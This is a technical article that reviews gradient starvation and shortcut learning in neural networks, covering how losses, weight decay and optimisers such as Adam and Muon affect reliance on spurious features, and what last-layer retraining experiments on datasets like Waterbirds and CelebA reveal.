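For a simple linear classifier, we can work out by hand how closely the directions match the features. One example is the spam filter from the previous section, with "contains a link" and "contains the word lottery" as its only inputs. If one spam message in ten contains "lottery", the strong direction gives that word only 11% of the weight it gives the link, so the strong direction is nearly the link and the weak direction is nearly "lottery". If half of the spam messages contain "lottery", the word gets 62% of the link's weight in the strong direction,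 and neither direction corresponds to a single feature.

The match fails completely in the first worked example of starvation. The two features had sizes 4 and 1 in every training example, so every row of G is (4, 1). Such a matrix has only one direction with any strength, which combines the two features in a ratio of four to one. By the theorem's definition, the worked example has only one feature, so there is no second feature to starve.

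The first feature still reduces the weight learned on the second, also under weight decay. With one training example and λ = 1, the final weight on the second feature is 0.40 if that feature is alone and 0.12 if the first feature is also present. This effect is much larger than the table shows for moderate strengths. The basic mechanism alone produces it, but the theorem's definition does not capture it.

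The problem is general because the columns of U are at right angles. Two columns with all positive entries would have a positive dot product, so they cannot be at right angles. So if one direction agrees with the label in every training example, every other direction must lower the margin of at least one example. In the first row of the table, the network can use only direction 2, and it gives the wrong class a probability of 53% on example 1.

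Two features that are each enough for the task, like chess and the red arrows, therefore cannot be two separate singular directions. Theorem 2 instead concerns a direction that helps with some examples and hurts with others, and it would be less surprising if a network failed to learn such a direction.

Pezeshki and colleagues connect the theory to an actual network in their two-moon experiment. They track two responses during training and find that widening the gap between the crescents raises z₁ and lowers z₂, as the theory suggests. However, the theorem changes one strength and holds everything else fixed, whereas widening the gap moves the training points, which changes both the directions and their strengths. The two directions also need not be the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The measurement is therefore consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it very directly.

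The responses also describe only the training examples. How the network classifies new inputs depends on their own gradients as well as on z.

### Which weight decay keeps the kernel fixed?

In the theorem, θ measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values, so the penalty pulls them back towards those values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls each weight towards zero. Pezeshki and colleagues present this shift of origin as being without loss of generality, but in a very wide network it changes the outcome.

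The derivation is well justified if the penalty pulls the weights towards their starting values. Clerico and Guedj (2023), in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training*, proved that the kernel then stays constant in the infinite-width limit. The penalty keeps the weights near their starting point, where the linear approximation is accurate. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

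Under ordinary weight decay, the kernel changes during training. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) studies infinitely wide networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant c multiplies the output by c^k. A ReLU network with k layers of weights and no bias terms is an example. Relying on a conjecture about wide networks, the paper derives that the kernel shrinks in proportion to e^(−2(k−1)λt), which is e^(−4λt) for three layers.

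The output also shrinks eventually. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari expect it to reach zero for commonly used losses when k is above 1. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same end point for the NTK regime, and finds that networks can avoid it if their features change enough during training. So in an infinitely wide network with ordinary weight decay, every response would end at zero, and the theorem's comparison of end points would be meaningless. People usually stop training real networks long before that, and those networks do learn features, but the theorem covers neither case.

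The kernel causes a different problem when there is no weight decay. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that under cross-entropy, a finite-width network's kernel does not stay near its infinite-width value as training continues. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel did stay close, the training loss would go to zero, which requires the outputs at the training points to go to infinity. The weights would then have to move without limit and the kernel would become unbounded, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed close.

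They also give a lower bound on how much the kernel changes during training, and the bound does not shrink as the network gets wider. In one experiment, the kernel of a network with 2,000 units per layer changed markedly as the network trained on six points around a circle. The same happened to a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even during 100,000 passes through the data. They conclude that NTK theory is a poor choice for studying classification.

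This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, whose penalty keeps the outputs finite. But it does mean that one can't let λ go to zero and apply the same analysis to a very wide network trained indefinitely. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that the kernel approximation is accurate only at large width, and point out that they ran all their experiments on ordinary networks outside the NTK regime. Yu and colleagues note that the kernel of a wide network stays close to its limiting value early in training, so without weight decay the approximation is more trustworthy for the order of learning than for the end point the theorem describes.

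## Does the effect depend on the loss or the optimiser?

Theorem 2 applies to cross-entropy with weight decay. Under squared error, starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues define it disappears, but a strong feature can still take nearly all the weight from a weak one under every loss discussed here. The choice of optimiser can matter more, because Adam and the newer optimiser Muon keep taking large steps when the gradient is small. Whether that makes a network more robust depends partly on whether the weaker feature is the core feature or the shortcut.

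### How fast the error signal falls

Two common alternatives to cross-entropy are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and squared error, ½(1 − m)². Both depend only on the margin m, so the gradient still splits into an error signal and the gradient of the logit. Only the error signal differs:

| Margin | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.5 |
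| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −4 |

Under hinge loss, the signal stays constant until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. Under squared error, it falls linearly as the margin grows and turns negative beyond 1, so gradient descent then makes the network less confident.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that, for a class with a single feature, the logit grows exponentially under hinge loss until it reaches its target of 1, while under cross-entropy it eventually grows only like the logarithm of training time. Their formulas imply that a logit starting at 0.01 reaches 1 after 2.3 units of time under hinge loss and 5.3 under cross-entropy. Reaching 99.99% confidence under cross-entropy takes about 630 units.

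Even such a strong gradient doesn't protect the rarer feature in the spam example, where every spam message contains a link and one in ten also contains "lottery". Suppose both weights start small and the link starts with ten times the weight of "lottery". The messages with both features reach a margin of 1 first, and from then on "lottery" gets no gradient. The final logit works out to about 0.095 for "lottery" alone, compared with 1 for a link alone, and this shortfall is permanent, unlike the delay under cross-entropy. If the link were absent from the data, "lottery" would reach 1 too.

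Squared error suppresses "lottery" even more. In a linear classifier trained on the same messages, the weight on "lottery" rises to about 0.08 and then falls back to zero. Once the link alone gives every spam message a margin of 1, any weight on "lottery" pushes some of them past the target, which increases the loss.

### Why squared error removes starvation as formally defined

In the wide-network model of the previous section, the training margins are m = Uz, and producing a response z_j requires the weights to move a distance of z_j/s_j. Squared error with weight decay is therefore

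½ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σⱼ z_j²/s_j²

The columns of U have length one and are at right angles, so the squared margins add up to the same total as the squared responses. Expanding the first term then leaves a separate problem for each direction, which is to minimise

½z_j² − c_j z_j + (λ/2) z_j²/s_j²

Here c_j is the sum of the entries in column j of U, that is, the sum of direction j's weights over the training examples. Setting the slope to zero gives

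z_j* = s_j²/(s_j² + λ) · c_j

This formula does not include the strength of any other direction, so strengthening direction 1 cannot change the response to direction 2. In the two-example calculation, with s₂ = 2 and λ = 1, the response to direction 2 stays at 0.16 as direction 1 gets stronger, whereas under cross-entropy it fell.

The directions are also independent during training. Each response approaches its final value at a rate of s_j² + λ, so without weight decay a direction of strength 1 takes a hundred times as long as one of strength 10. If training stops early, the network may well have learned little along the weak direction. But the strong direction didn't cause this, and removing it would not speed up learning along the weak one.

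Pezeshki and colleagues point out that squared error gives a linearised network these simpler dynamics. They also cite evidence that classifiers trained with squared error are more robust, and conjecture that this is because they lack gradient starvation. Their main reservation is that, in practice, squared error needs a target for the logit, and some photographs of cats are more cat-like than others.

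The spam example is a reason to doubt the conjecture. Squared error produces no starvation there by the formal definition, yet "lottery" gets no weight. The definition is based on singular directions, which may not match the features people care about.

### Two features that always occur together

The mismatch is greatest when two features occur in every example. Suppose the first always has size 10 and the second size 1, so that x₁ = 10y and x₂ = y, and we train a linear classifier from zero by gradient descent. As in the first worked example, both updates share one error signal, so w₁ moves ten times as far as w₂. The first feature then contributes 100 times as much to the logit, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, as the second, which supplies 1/101 of it, or about 1%.

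This holds at every point in training under cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared error. Ordinary weight decay doesn't change that, because it shrinks both weights by the same percentage.

Under squared error without weight decay, for example, the second feature ends up contributing 0.0099 to a margin of 1, whereas it would contribute the full 1 if trained alone. An input with only the second feature still gets the right label because the logit has the right sign, but a small amount of the first feature pointing the other way is enough to flip the label.

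The data again contain only one direction, so this is starvation in the everyday sense but not by the formal definition. Changing the loss doesn't help. The 1% comes from how gradient descent divides each step between the weights, so changing the optimiser is more promising.

### Can larger steps bring the error signal back?

A larger learning rate can make a difference when the shortcut has exceptions, but not when the features always occur together, because every step then still moves their weights in a ratio of ten to one.

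Suppose the network so far uses only the shortcut, which is wrong on 2.5% of the training examples. It gives the ordinary examples a margin of m and the exceptions a margin of −m. Under cross-entropy, the two groups' gradients on the shortcut's weight cancel when m is about 3.7. With small steps, training settles near this point, where each ordinary example has an error signal of only 0.025. Large steps can overshoot it. The network is then confidently wrong on the exceptions, and their error signals, which are close to 1, push the shortcut's weight back down.

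If m swings between 1 and 6 as a result, the average error signal on the ordinary examples is about 0.14, more than five times as large. That leaves more gradient for the core feature. These numbers only illustrate how the mechanism could work, and a real network might not behave this way.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* provides some evidence that the effect depends on the learning rate, which is an optimiser setting. In its Double MNIST dataset, each image has two handwritten digits side by side. The dimmer left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate on images where the two digits were no longer correlated. The paper reports the same pattern on other datasets, including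 CelebA, and its analysis emphasises confident mistakes on examples that break the correlation. This fits the account above, although it isn't a direct measurement of the gradient available to the core feature.

### Adam adjusts each weight separately

Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Its first step is the same as a step of sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

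In the example with sizes 10 and 1, the first weight's gradient is always ten times as large as the second's. Dividing each gradient by its own magnitude cancels the difference, so the two weights grow equally. The weaker feature then supplies 1/11 of the logit, or 9%, instead of 1%.

Adam's advantage in the simple example relies on each feature having its own weight. Suppose the classifier instead receives the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2. The information is the same, and gradient descent still gives the weaker feature 1%. But Adam now puts equal weights on the sum and the difference, which cancels the weaker feature. A feature like the shape of a cat is spread over thousands of pixels, so Adam's advantage may not carry over to photographs.

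Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found an advantage for Adam in several more realistic settings. Their theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained on data that resemble the separated two moons, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate accounts for most of the separation between the classes, but the best boundary also uses the vertical one. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary from the horizontal coordinate alone, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that uses both.

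The proof uses a linear loss, −m, whose error signal is 1 at every margin. Because that signal never fades, gradient starvation cannot cause the straight boundary here. This is another reason for caution about the two-moon demonstration, where the boundary stayed straight even with Adam.

Vasudeva and colleagues then trained networks on cross-entropy with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. They used three artificial tasks:

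- **Coloured patch.** The network separates the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. A patch in the corner is red for one class and green for the other, and the test images have the colours swapped.
- **Dominoes.** Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time in training.
- **Boolean strings.** The core feature is a complicated function of eight entries, and the shortcut is a single entry that has a correlation of 0.9 with the label.

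| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, test accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean strings, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Boolean strings, correlation with the core feature after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Networks trained with Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments. The refitting rows suggest that these networks had learned more about the core feature, as well as using it more. Still, 14% accuracy on the worst group of dominoes is very poor, and Adam did not prevent the failure in the 2018 brightness test either.

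On the coloured-patch task, Adam produced larger training margins than SGD while relying less on the patch. Larger margins should make starvation worse, but Adam may avoid this because it rescales its steps. If all the gradients shrink a hundredfold, its steps eventually return to their former size.

### Muon evens out directions

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It splits the gradient of that matrix, with momentum, into singular directions and sets all their strengths to about 1, so the weights move as far along a weak direction as along a strong one. These directions belong to one layer's gradient at one step and differ from the directions in the kernel derivation. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which drops the momentum and computes the directions exactly.

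This has two separate consequences for starvation. The first is that a fading error signal no longer slows training, because a spectral step has the same size however small the signal is. In the first worked example, with features of sizes 4 and 1, gradient descent needed about 5 × 10^37 steps before the weaker feature contributed 5 to the margin. With steps of fixed length 0.01 in the same direction, it would need about 2,100.

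When two features form separate directions in a layer's gradient, spectral descent moves the weights equally along both. But if the features always occur together in a linear classifier, the gradient has only one direction, so spectral descent can't even out their shares of the logit. With features of sizes 10 and 1, the weaker one would still supply 1% of the logit.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, show that one spectral step guarantees a larger drop in the loss than one ordinary step when a measure of how evenly the gradient is spread over its directions exceeds a similar measure for the layer's inputs. The gradient's measure is 2 for two equally strong directions, but only 1.2 if their strengths are 10 and 1. The inputs' measure is never below 1. So when one direction dominates the gradient, as it might under starvation, the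 guarantee gives spectral steps little or no advantage in lowering the loss, even though they favour the weak direction more than ordinary steps do.

The optimiser changes the order in which deep linear networks learn. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe this result in *To Use or not to Use Muon* and credit it to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025). Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one after another, strongest first, and a direction of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Spectral descent learns them all at the same rate, and finishes the weaker ones first because they have smaller values to reach. The analysis uses squared error, so learning strong directions first does not require starvation.

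*Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies a nonlinear network, also under squared error. The output depends on one direction of the input, while another direction varies much more but carries no information about the output. Early in training by gradient descent, the network's component along the uninformative direction grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to that direction's variance. If that variance is 11 times that of the other directions, the paper's equations imply that the uninformative component grows at nearly four times the rate of the useful one. Under spectral descent, both components grow equally at first.

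In simulations with a wider range of variances, gradient descent had barely found the useful direction by the end, whereas spectral descent had made substantial progress. Unlike a shortcut, the useless direction in these simulations doesn't predict the label, so the result is only indirectly relevant to reliance on shortcuts.

### When does evening out help?

In the experiment closest to starvation, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network with cross-entropy on images of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly during training. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the wrong place.

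The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer. The one trained with Muon began to use the added pixel earlier, and by the end of training it followed the pixel more often than the digit when the two disagreed. At its best point in training, SGD was more accurate than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better than SGD as the pixel became more intense.

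They attribute this to which feature is stronger. SGD mainly learns the stronger feature, while Muon learns features more evenly. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so SGD learns less of the shortcut than Muon does. An intense pixel makes the shortcut stronger, and SGD then learns too little about the digit. This also explains why the results of Vasudeva and colleagues consistently favour Adam, since the shortcut is the easier feature in their tasks.

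Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, show that an optimiser's advantage can have a different cause. They trained networks with one hidden layer on a task with three patterns, which occurred in 60%, 30% and 10% of examples. In each pattern, the label was the product of two hidden signs. The inputs also contained a shortcut and a lot of irrelevant noise. In a second experiment, they kept the noise but froze the first-layer weights attached to it at their random starting values.

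They also trained networks on products of up to 20 signs without any shortcut or irrelevant inputs. These are hard to learn because no smaller group of the signs says anything about the label. The table gives the test accuracies, with momentum added to SGD:

| Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest pattern | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest pattern, background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
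| Product of 10 signs | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Product of 11 signs | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

In ordinary training, Muon was 12 points better than SGD on the rarest pattern but only about one point better overall. With the background weights frozen, all three optimisers improved greatly and Muon's advantage over SGD disappeared. The patterns were just as rare as before, so rarity alone cannot explain the original gap. Adapting to the noise seems to have been the larger obstacle, and Muon handled it better.

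For the products of 10 and 11 signs, the ranking reverses and SGD does best. Zhang and Liu point out that the Boolean strings on which Adam beat SGD were easier in one respect, because a single entry of the core feature already gave some information about the label. Without such information, Adam and Muon lost their advantage. The sign products involved no competing feature that could have reduced the error first, so gradient starvation cannot explain the differences between the optimisers there.

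## Is the suppressed feature missing from the network or only unused?

A network can learn a feature without using it. When a classifier relies on a shortcut, refitting only its final layer often recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the network must already have contained the core feature. The strongest version of the starvation claim is that the network never learns the suppressed feature. This is true in at least one theoretical model and in some extreme experiments. The evidence is better for a weaker version, in which the network learns the feature slowly and gives it too little weight.

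### Absent, weak and unused features

This question hardly arises in the kernel regime, where training never changes the features, but an ordinary network learns its features during training. Its last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers for each input, called the representation, and the final linear layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of those numbers.

Suppose a network trained on CelebA ignores hair colour. There are three possible reasons:

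- **Absent:** nothing in the representation reliably depends on hair colour.
- **Weak:** the representation contains hair colour, but so faintly that the final layer would need large weights to use it, and these would amplify noise too.
- **Unused:** the representation contains hair colour clearly, but the final layer gives much more weight to gender.

All three can produce the same poor accuracy on blond men. Last-layer retraining helps to tell them apart. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new final layer, usually on data where the shortcut fails. If the new classifier does well, hair colour was in the representation; otherwise it was absent or too weak to use.

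Starvation could cause any of the three. The final layer is a linear classifier, so a feature that is small in the representation can contribute very little to the logit, as in the earlier linear examples. Finding a feature in the representation therefore shows that the network learned it, but starvation may still explain why the network doesn't use it.

### A theory of features that never form

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, ask why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights and each already fits the training data perfectly. They argue that this happens because images are "multi-view", meaning that each class has several features that would each be enough to identify it. For example, one can recognise a car by its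 headlights, wheels or windows.

Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples have both features, 10% have only the first and 10% have only the second. Every example also contains a faint trace of one of the other class's features.

The network quickly learns one feature per class, such as headlights for cars. These features are enough to classify 90% of the examples, so their error signals fade. The other 10% still have strong error signals, but there are too few of them for the network to learn another feature, such as wheels, so it memorises them from their noise instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, while test accuracy stays at 90%.

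Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network trained on cross-entropy, with many classes and two features per class. If a share μ of the examples largely lacks one of their class's two features, the trained network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples, which are those whose main feature it never learned.

The random starting weights determine which feature dominates, and the shape of the activation function turns a small lead into a large one. For small inputs, the activation grows like the fourth power of the input, so a unit's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to the cube of the response's current size. By this rule alone, a response that starts 10% larger than another grows a hundredfold while the other grows only 2.4-fold. The fading error signal then stops the smaller response from catching up, so in this model starvation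 preserves the gap but doesn't create it.

The final layer in the theorem adds up the hidden units and has no trainable weights. A feature therefore can't be present but outweighed because the final weights were badly chosen, as it could be in an ordinary network.

The best argument for starvation comes from knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to match the outputs of an ensemble instead of the original labels. Suppose a car image contains a faint trace of a cat feature. The ensemble has learned all the features, so its outputs for "car" and "cat" are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that lacks this cat feature outputs 2 to 0, and has to learn the feature to remove the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the distilled network learns all the features, even though it has the same architecture and training images as the original network. The original network could have learned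 them too, but once it fitted the images, the labels produced almost no gradient for learning more features.

Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a single network reached 76.4% accuracy, an ensemble of ten networks with the same architecture reached 81.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble reached 79.0%. Training the ten networks together as one large network gave only 73.2%, so size doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. In NTK-style linearised networks, distillation generally failed to pass on the ensemble's advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the kernel regime cannot explain that advantage.

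These accuracies don't show that a single network lacks the second feature, because an ensemble could also help if every network had learned all the features but weighted them differently. The competing features are also all legitimate, so the theory doesn't directly concern shortcuts.

### Recovering features the network ignores

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for core features in networks that relied on a shortcut. They used three versions of the dominoes task, in which the bottom half of the image showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half again determined the label. The top half showed a 0 or 1, which matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. The networks started from random weights.

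When the match was perfect, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new final layer, fitted to images in which the two halves were unrelated, could classify the bottom half accurately for the digits and the clothes, though not for the vehicles. When the match was 99% or 95%, the new layer was nearly as accurate on all three as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

A control experiment in the appendix weakens part of this result. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top digit alone, so these networks could not learn about the bottom half. Refitting the final layer still gave 92.5% accuracy on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Apparently, features that distinguish 0 from 1 also help distinguish coats from dresses.

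With a perfect shortcut, only the bottom digits clearly beat this control, at 99% against 92%. The results for clothes and vehicles were about the same as the control, so they give little reason to think the network learned anything about the bottom half. With 1% or 5% exceptions, all three beat the control.

The vehicles are therefore good evidence for the strong version of starvation. The network could learn them, since it did when just 1% of the training images were exceptions. Without exceptions, it apparently learned almost nothing about them.

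A five-class test with coloured digits gave a similar result. When colour matched the label in every training image, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the colour shortcut. The test had no control network trained on colour alone, so it is unclear how much of the 77% came from features learned by training on digits.

Results on the Waterbirds dataset show most directly that a network can recognise a core feature and still give a shortcut too much weight. The dataset contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of training images. A pretrained network fine-tuned on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures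 were 38.4% and 94%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so the background's contribution could outweigh the bird's.

Refitting the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on all four standard benchmarks, again using pretrained networks:

| Dataset | Before refitting | After refitting |
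|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words like "never" are the shortcut. The smaller gains on the two text datasets make it more plausible that features are weak or missing there, although these tasks may simply be harder.

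### Does robust training produce better features?

If starvation keeps core features out of the representation, a method that keeps the error signal strong should produce better representations. Group DRO, which comes close to such a method, minimises the loss on whichever group the network currently handles worst. It therefore gives extra weight to the exceptions, whose labels only the core feature predicts.

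*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared group DRO with standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After each network's final layer was refitted on balanced data, the figures were 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for standard training. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust methods tested beat standard training by more than one or two percentage points after refitting. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from refitting, except on satellite images, where the refitting data came from later years than the training data. Group DRO thus seems to improve the final layer rather than the features.

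Weight decay showed a similar pattern on CelebA. The network trained without it had worst-group accuracy about five points below the best setting, but the highest of all after refitting. In the kernel theorem, starvation is permanent because of weight decay, whereas here weight decay mainly affected the final layer, where it reduced reliance on the shortcut.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that gradient starvation keeps features out of the representation, but they used pretrained networks, and none of the methods was designed to prevent starvation. Izmailov and colleagues list testing such methods as future work.

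### How much comes from pretraining?

Most of these image networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of this pretraining from that of training on the dataset itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting the final layer on balanced data:

| Training before refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
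|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Target dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then target dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from pretraining on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a larger network, which reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. A network trained on Waterbirds alone does much worse, but the dataset has only about 4,800 training images, so the poor result could be due to a lack of data rather than starvation.

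CelebA is more informative because one network was trained on it from random weights, and so had no pretrained features. Refitting raised that network's worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, so it must have learned to represent hair colour even while relying on gender. But hair colour is a fairly simple feature, and a network trained only to recognise gender might also learn some of it. A control like the one for the dominoes would help test this.

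### Why would the final layer choose the wrong weights?

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why refitting the last layer can help even when the new data are still unbalanced. Refitting gave no improvement when the new data had the same mix of groups as the training data, but it helped a lot when the mix was more even. The experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that training squeezes the representations of each class together around the majority's average, and that unseen data would avoid this problem.

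The final layer therefore seems to have weights that suit its training data. This could happen without starvation, because if a network can't identify every bird with certainty, also using the background reduces its average error, as long as the background usually indicates the right answer. But starvation could also occur in the new layer when its training data are as unbalanced as the original data, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

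### When the representation is the problem

Refitting works less well if the core feature is an imperfect guide to the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network trained with squared error, in which the core feature and the shortcut each predict the label with some noise. The lowest training loss comes from using both, with the core feature getting the share

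α = (shortcut noise)² / [(core noise)² + (shortcut noise)²]

α is 80% if the shortcut is twice as noisy as the core feature, and 20% if it is half as noisy.

In the second case, suppose the representation is a single number that combines the core feature with weight 0.2 and the shortcut with weight 0.8. Refitting can only rescale this number. Restoring the core feature's weight to 1 means multiplying both weights by five, which raises the shortcut's weight to 4. The shortcut is pure noise in the new setting, so the classifier's output must either include this noise or give the core feature too little weight. In the first case, restoring the core feature would leave the shortcut with a weight of only 0.25.

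Ye and colleagues prove that the error after refitting approaches the best possible value as the core feature's noise becomes small relative to the shortcut's, but can be far from it when that noise is relatively large. They found the same pattern in dominoes experiments with pretrained networks. Training improved the accuracy after refitting when the core feature was less noisy than the shortcut, but could otherwise leave the features worse than they were after pretraining.

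This is a clear example of a weak feature, but not of gradient starvation in the formal sense. The low weight is optimal for the training data, and it arises under squared error, which makes the singular directions independent of each other. Poor results after refitting therefore don't prove starvation either.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin and no malignant case did. Refitting had mixed effects:

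| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The classifier found more cancers but raised more false alarms. To see why, Le and colleagues mapped which parts of the photographs activated individual hidden units. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, but a third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new final layer can give such a unit more or less weight, but it can't separate the two features the unit responds to.

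Le and colleagues acknowledge that these maps are not always reliable. The refitted accuracies are also oddly higher when both classes have patches. Le and colleagues had to add the patches to the malignant photographs, so the new classifier may have learned to tell added patches from real ones. In that case, its 98.6% accuracy would be weak evidence that it can recognise cancer.

### How fast does the core feature develop?

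A single test at the end of training can't show whether the network learned the core feature early or late. Qiu and colleagues tracked the core feature and the shortcut over time in networks trained from scratch on their strings of +1s and −1s. They also derived how much a learned shortcut slows learning of the core feature.

Suppose the shortcut matches the label in a share r of examples, and the network has learned to use it as well as cross-entropy allows. The network then gives the shortcut's answer a probability of r. The error signal is 1 − r on ordinary examples and r on exceptions, and the average is

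r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

Before training, the average was one half, so the gradient available to the core feature is 4r(1 − r) times what it would have been without the shortcut, where r is the fraction of examples the shortcut gets right. This is 36% for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, 4% at 99% and 0.4% at 99.9%. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the examples the shortcut gets wrong, however rare they are.

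This is perhaps the clearest formula for starvation when the shortcut has exceptions. The slowdown can be severe but is finite, which fits the earlier finding that the network eventually learned the core feature even when the shortcut was 99% reliable.

LaBonte and Muthukumar obtain the same average error signal in a simplified version of their model with a fixed share of exceptions. Learning the shortcut also increases a unit's output weight, which speeds up the unit's learning of the core feature and partly offsets the slowdown. By their formula, reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes the core feature take more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut.

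Starvation is only one reason the network learns the core feature late. In Qiu and colleagues' setting, the label is a product of several entries in a string, and each additional entry in the product divides the initial gradient by roughly the square root of the string's length, or about ten for a string of 100 entries. A complex core feature would therefore develop slowly even without a shortcut.

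Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of hidden units learned the two features. When a unit's weights on the shortcut are large enough, the shortcut alone determines whether the unit is active, and its weights on the core feature then receive no gradient, so other units have to learn that feature. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network might have too few units left to ever learn it. The feature would then be missing because of limited capacity, even if the error signal stayed strong.

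Refitting the final layer works because the shortcut and core units form separate groups, so refitting can reduce the weights on the shortcut units without changing those on the core units. The improvement was largest early in training, when the core feature was already in the representation but the network still relied mainly on the shortcut. So a feature can be absent, then weak, then unused during the same training run.

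LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations, where more units learned the core feature when exceptions were more common. In image networks, Qiu and colleagues refitted the final layer once for each feature and found that mostly different units received large weights each time. The division isn't always this clear, as the mixed units in the skin-lesion network show.

### Is the shortcut confined to the last layer?

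*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds effects of the shortcut throughout the network. It compares networks trained on data with and without a shortcut, and measures how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean images. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing information about the core feature. The final layer can't restore information that earlier layers have lost.

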